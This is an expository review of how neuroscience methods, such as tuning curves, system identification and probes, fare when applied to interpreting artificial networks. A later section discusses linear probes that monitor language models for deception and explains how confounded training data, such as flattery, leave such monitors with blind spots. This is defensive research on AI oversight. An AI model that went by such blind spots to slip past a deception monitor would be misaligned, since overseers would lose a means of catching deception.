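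To see why a feature might not have its own unit, suppose that the next layer receives the activations $h$ through weights $W$. Rotating the activations by any rotation $R$ and adjusting the weights to match leaves the result unchanged:

$$(W R^{\top})(R h) = W h$$

A layer might have one unit for dogs and one for grass. After a rotation of 45 degrees, one unit responds to the sum of the two original activations and the other to their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The next layer receives the same information, but neither unit now has a simple name.

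*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) argues that simple biological facts prevent this kind of rotation in brains. Firing rates can't be negative, so no neuron can directly represent "grass minus dog" when there is more dog than grass. Firing also uses energy. In the paper's models, such constraints give single neurons interpretable responses. If the argument is right, naming a neuron after its tuning is safer than naming a unit that way in a network without these constraints.

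The difference between brains and artificial networks isn't absolute. Like neurons' firing rates, the activations of units in many image networks can't go below zero, while the activations passed between a language model's layers usually can. That may be one reason mixing AlexNet's units destroyed most of its concept detectors, whereas random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as its units. Brains also contain neurons with mixed responses. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could decode features of a task even after excluding the neurons individually selective for them. Probes can work with mixed units because they combine many units, but combining them also gives the researcher many more directions to choose from.

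Language has no equivalent of turning a grating by ten degrees, which changes only its orientation. Making a sentence more ambitious also changes its words, and perhaps its length and tone. Even the matched pairs that Abdelwahab and colleagues used differed enough in wording to reveal most of the answers.

Images are easier to control than text. A study described by He and colleagues gave pictures of objects the wrong texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and showed that image-recognition networks relied more on texture than on shape. A few properties of text are just as easy to change. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, varied only the dose in a message about a painkiller. But there is no obvious way to vary ambition or honesty alone.

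### Testing the methods on artificial networks

Researchers can freely observe and alter artificial networks, so they can use them to test whether neuroscience's methods work. Lindsay (2022) proposed doing this systematically in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. Artificial networks are a fairer test than a microprocessor because, like brains, they learn from experience, and their many simple units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do.

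Lindsay would judge a method by whether it leads to a prediction that a further experiment confirms. In a hypothetical example, a network recognises handwritten digits despite visual noise, and an analysis divides its activity into components related to the digit and components related to the noise. If that description is right, removing the noise components should make the network more accurate. The analysis could also fail to separate the components, suggest something too vague to test, or lead to a prediction that turns out to be wrong. Lindsay also recommends choosing the methods and networks in advance and publishing every result, including failures.

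This is a proposal rather than a set of results, though Lindsay reviews earlier studies of one tool, the tuning curve. In those studies, a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the network's performance, and strong selectivity could even go with worse performance. Hu and colleagues add that some interpretable units do affect behaviour when researchers manipulate them. A tuning curve therefore can't show whether a unit matters.

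*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) directly tests another way of comparing artificial networks with the brain. Neuroscientists often check how well each network predicts the recorded activity of neurons, and treat the best predictor as the best model. But very different networks get almost the same score for the visual areas V2, V4 and IT. They might all be equally good models, or the method might be unable to tell them apart.

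Han and colleagues tested the comparison by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew. They compared this stand-in with six candidates, including ordinary image-recognition networks, a transformer and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back into the network. The stand-in had one of the same six designs, but was usually trained from a different random start. The team showed the stand-in and each candidate 3,200 images of synthetic objects, recorded 3,000 units in each layer of the stand-in, and used linear regression to predict those units' activity from each candidate's.

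The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but not all. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the best match was CORnet-S, a recurrent network. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain area might have wrongly concluded that the area was recurrent. The mismatch occurred even though the data had no noise and the correct architecture was among the candidates.

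A method that compares overall patterns of similarity between images did better. It always ranked the right design highest, though some wrong designs came close. The gap widened when the team recorded every unit instead of a sample, so scarce recordings caused part of the problem.

The choice of images mattered too. Han and colleagues measured how well the scores separated right from wrong designs with an index of the same form as the orientation index:

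$$\text{identifiability} = \frac{S_{right} - S_{wrong}}{S_{right} + S_{wrong}}$$

$S_{right}$ is the score of the correct design, and $S_{wrong}$ is the average score of the others. The index was lower for images of texture and noise than for synthetic objects or photographs, even in early layers. Other researchers had used the same texture images to show how V2 differs from V1, so a stimulus set can be excellent for one question but poor as a general test. However, there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with about 3,000 synthetic objects and about 3,000 photographs, which may explain part of the difference.

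Han and colleagues also asked a broader question that interests neuroscientists, whether a system uses convolution or attention. Convolution applies the same small filter across an image, while attention lets distant parts exchange information directly. The team compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, leaving out the target's exact design, and the two groups' scores overlapped in most layers. Natural images and more recordings are unlikely to be enough to tell the two designs apart. The team suggests creating stimuli to which they should respond differently, for instance by testing whether distant parts of an image affect each other. Rust and Movshon had recommended a similar approach for V1.

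Lindsay disagrees somewhat with Han's team about what makes a good test. Han's team knew the right answer, which makes errors easy to count. Lindsay prefers networks whose workings nobody yet understands, because a researcher who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it. Jonas and Kording's search for the chip's clock shows this is a reasonable worry. But when nobody knows the answer, confirming a prediction doesn't rule out another explanation that makes the same prediction, so both kinds of test are worth doing.

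### What to borrow from neuroscience

Several groups have tried to turn neuroscience's experience into advice. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) recommends describing what a network does, the steps it takes, and the parts that carry out those steps. He and colleagues recommend the same, and they especially stress studying behaviour carefully before looking for its mechanism. For example, a researcher who wants to find deception inside a model should first define what counts as deception and learn when the model does it.

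Vilas and colleagues argue that researchers cannot avoid bias by starting from the smallest parts without a theory. Someone still has to decide which parts to record, which inputs to vary and which behaviours to measure. They cite attempts to map the brain in complete detail, which explained much less about cognition than promised. The criticism also applies to sparse autoencoders, since their results depend on the training text and on how people name the features.

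Hu and colleagues base all their other advice on the principle that results depend on how they are measured. They want researchers to ask how much of a result comes from the method used to obtain it, and then to separate claims about whether information is present, whether the network uses it, what a component does with it, and how the components work together.

Every result depends on some measurement, so the starting principle is almost too broad to be useful on its own, until researchers change the measurement and see what stays the same. Hu and colleagues cite a study of sparse autoencoders in which individual features differed between training runs, while the larger subspaces they occupied were reproducible, so a claim about the subspace would be safer than a claim about one feature.

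Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that what researchers can discover about a model depends on how they can interact with it. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, researchers can't tell whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic if the two always change together in the examples.

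Joshi goes beyond a general warning about bias by specifying which new observation researchers need, as with pain and texture. But all four groups offer mainly arguments and examples, which show that the mistakes happen without showing that following the advice prevents them.

### When the concept is fixed in advance

Most of this criticism is irrelevant to a probe that monitors for one known behaviour, such as deception, because the probe doesn't need to detect anything else. Joshi and colleagues' framework explains why monitoring also requires less certainty about the network. A probe only needs a boundary that separates two classes of input, whereas editing a particular fact requires identifying the individual elements that represent it. Two probes can therefore point in quite different directions and both be good monitors.

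The choice of examples still matters. Suppose that 95% of the deceptive texts in a probe dataset contain flattery and none of the honest ones do. A probe that has learned to detect flattery will catch 95% of the deceptive texts in a similar test set. If only 40% of deceptive messages in actual use contain flattery, it will catch only 40% of them. Joshi and colleagues make this point against the view that interpretability researchers need only show success on a well-chosen practical task. Such success is informative only if whatever produced it will also be present in actual use.

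Choosing the concept in advance is right for monitoring, but it doesn't make the probe's accuracy any more general. A monitor for deception can't show that a model is safe in other ways, so people who treat it as a general check may be misled when it flags nothing.

### Better ways to test and report a probe

Researchers can reduce these problems without giving up probes, most easily by reporting the dataset as part of the claim. "Layer 15 encodes ambition" could become "a linear probe on layer 15 separates short texts with and without ambition, written by one language model, with 91% accuracy". Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings, which suggests that more careful wording would help.

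A probe should also face rival concepts. If ambitious texts more often mention the future, the researcher can write texts with all four combinations of ambition and future tense, and check which one the probe follows. Vilas and colleagues call for severe tests, which are likely to expose a claim if it is false. Suppose that a probe passes a test 90% of the time when the network represents the concept and 60% of the time when it represents only a rival. Passing then raises the odds in favour of the concept by a factor of

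$$\frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5$$

If the rival would pass only 5% of the time, the factor is 18. The second test is far more informative, although the probe may get the same score on both.

Testing on broad data can reveal rival explanations that nobody thought of. The inputs that a model receives in actual use, which He and colleagues suggest studying, are perhaps the closest equivalent of natural stimuli. But random samples contain too few examples of rare concepts. If a concept appears in one text in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 texts will contain about one example, so researchers also need to collect examples deliberately.

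He and colleagues also recommend using encoding models to measure how much of a layer's activity the known features leave unexplained. In the example with 100 units, this would show that the concept accounts for only 4% of the variance. But Lampinen's network shows that a small amount of unexplained activity can still matter, because a feature with 5% of the variance was responsible for half of the network's task. Researchers should also check what the network can still do when they remove the unexplained activity.

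Finally, they can try the method on a system whose workings they know. They could train a small network to use one feature and ignore another that usually accompanies it, then see whether the method picks the right one. The method's error rate may be different in a large language model. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026), which deals with tests moved from brains to language models, proposes checking for this by simulating data for which the right answer is known and running the test on them in the new setting. This check can miss a problem that its designers didn't think to include in the simulation.
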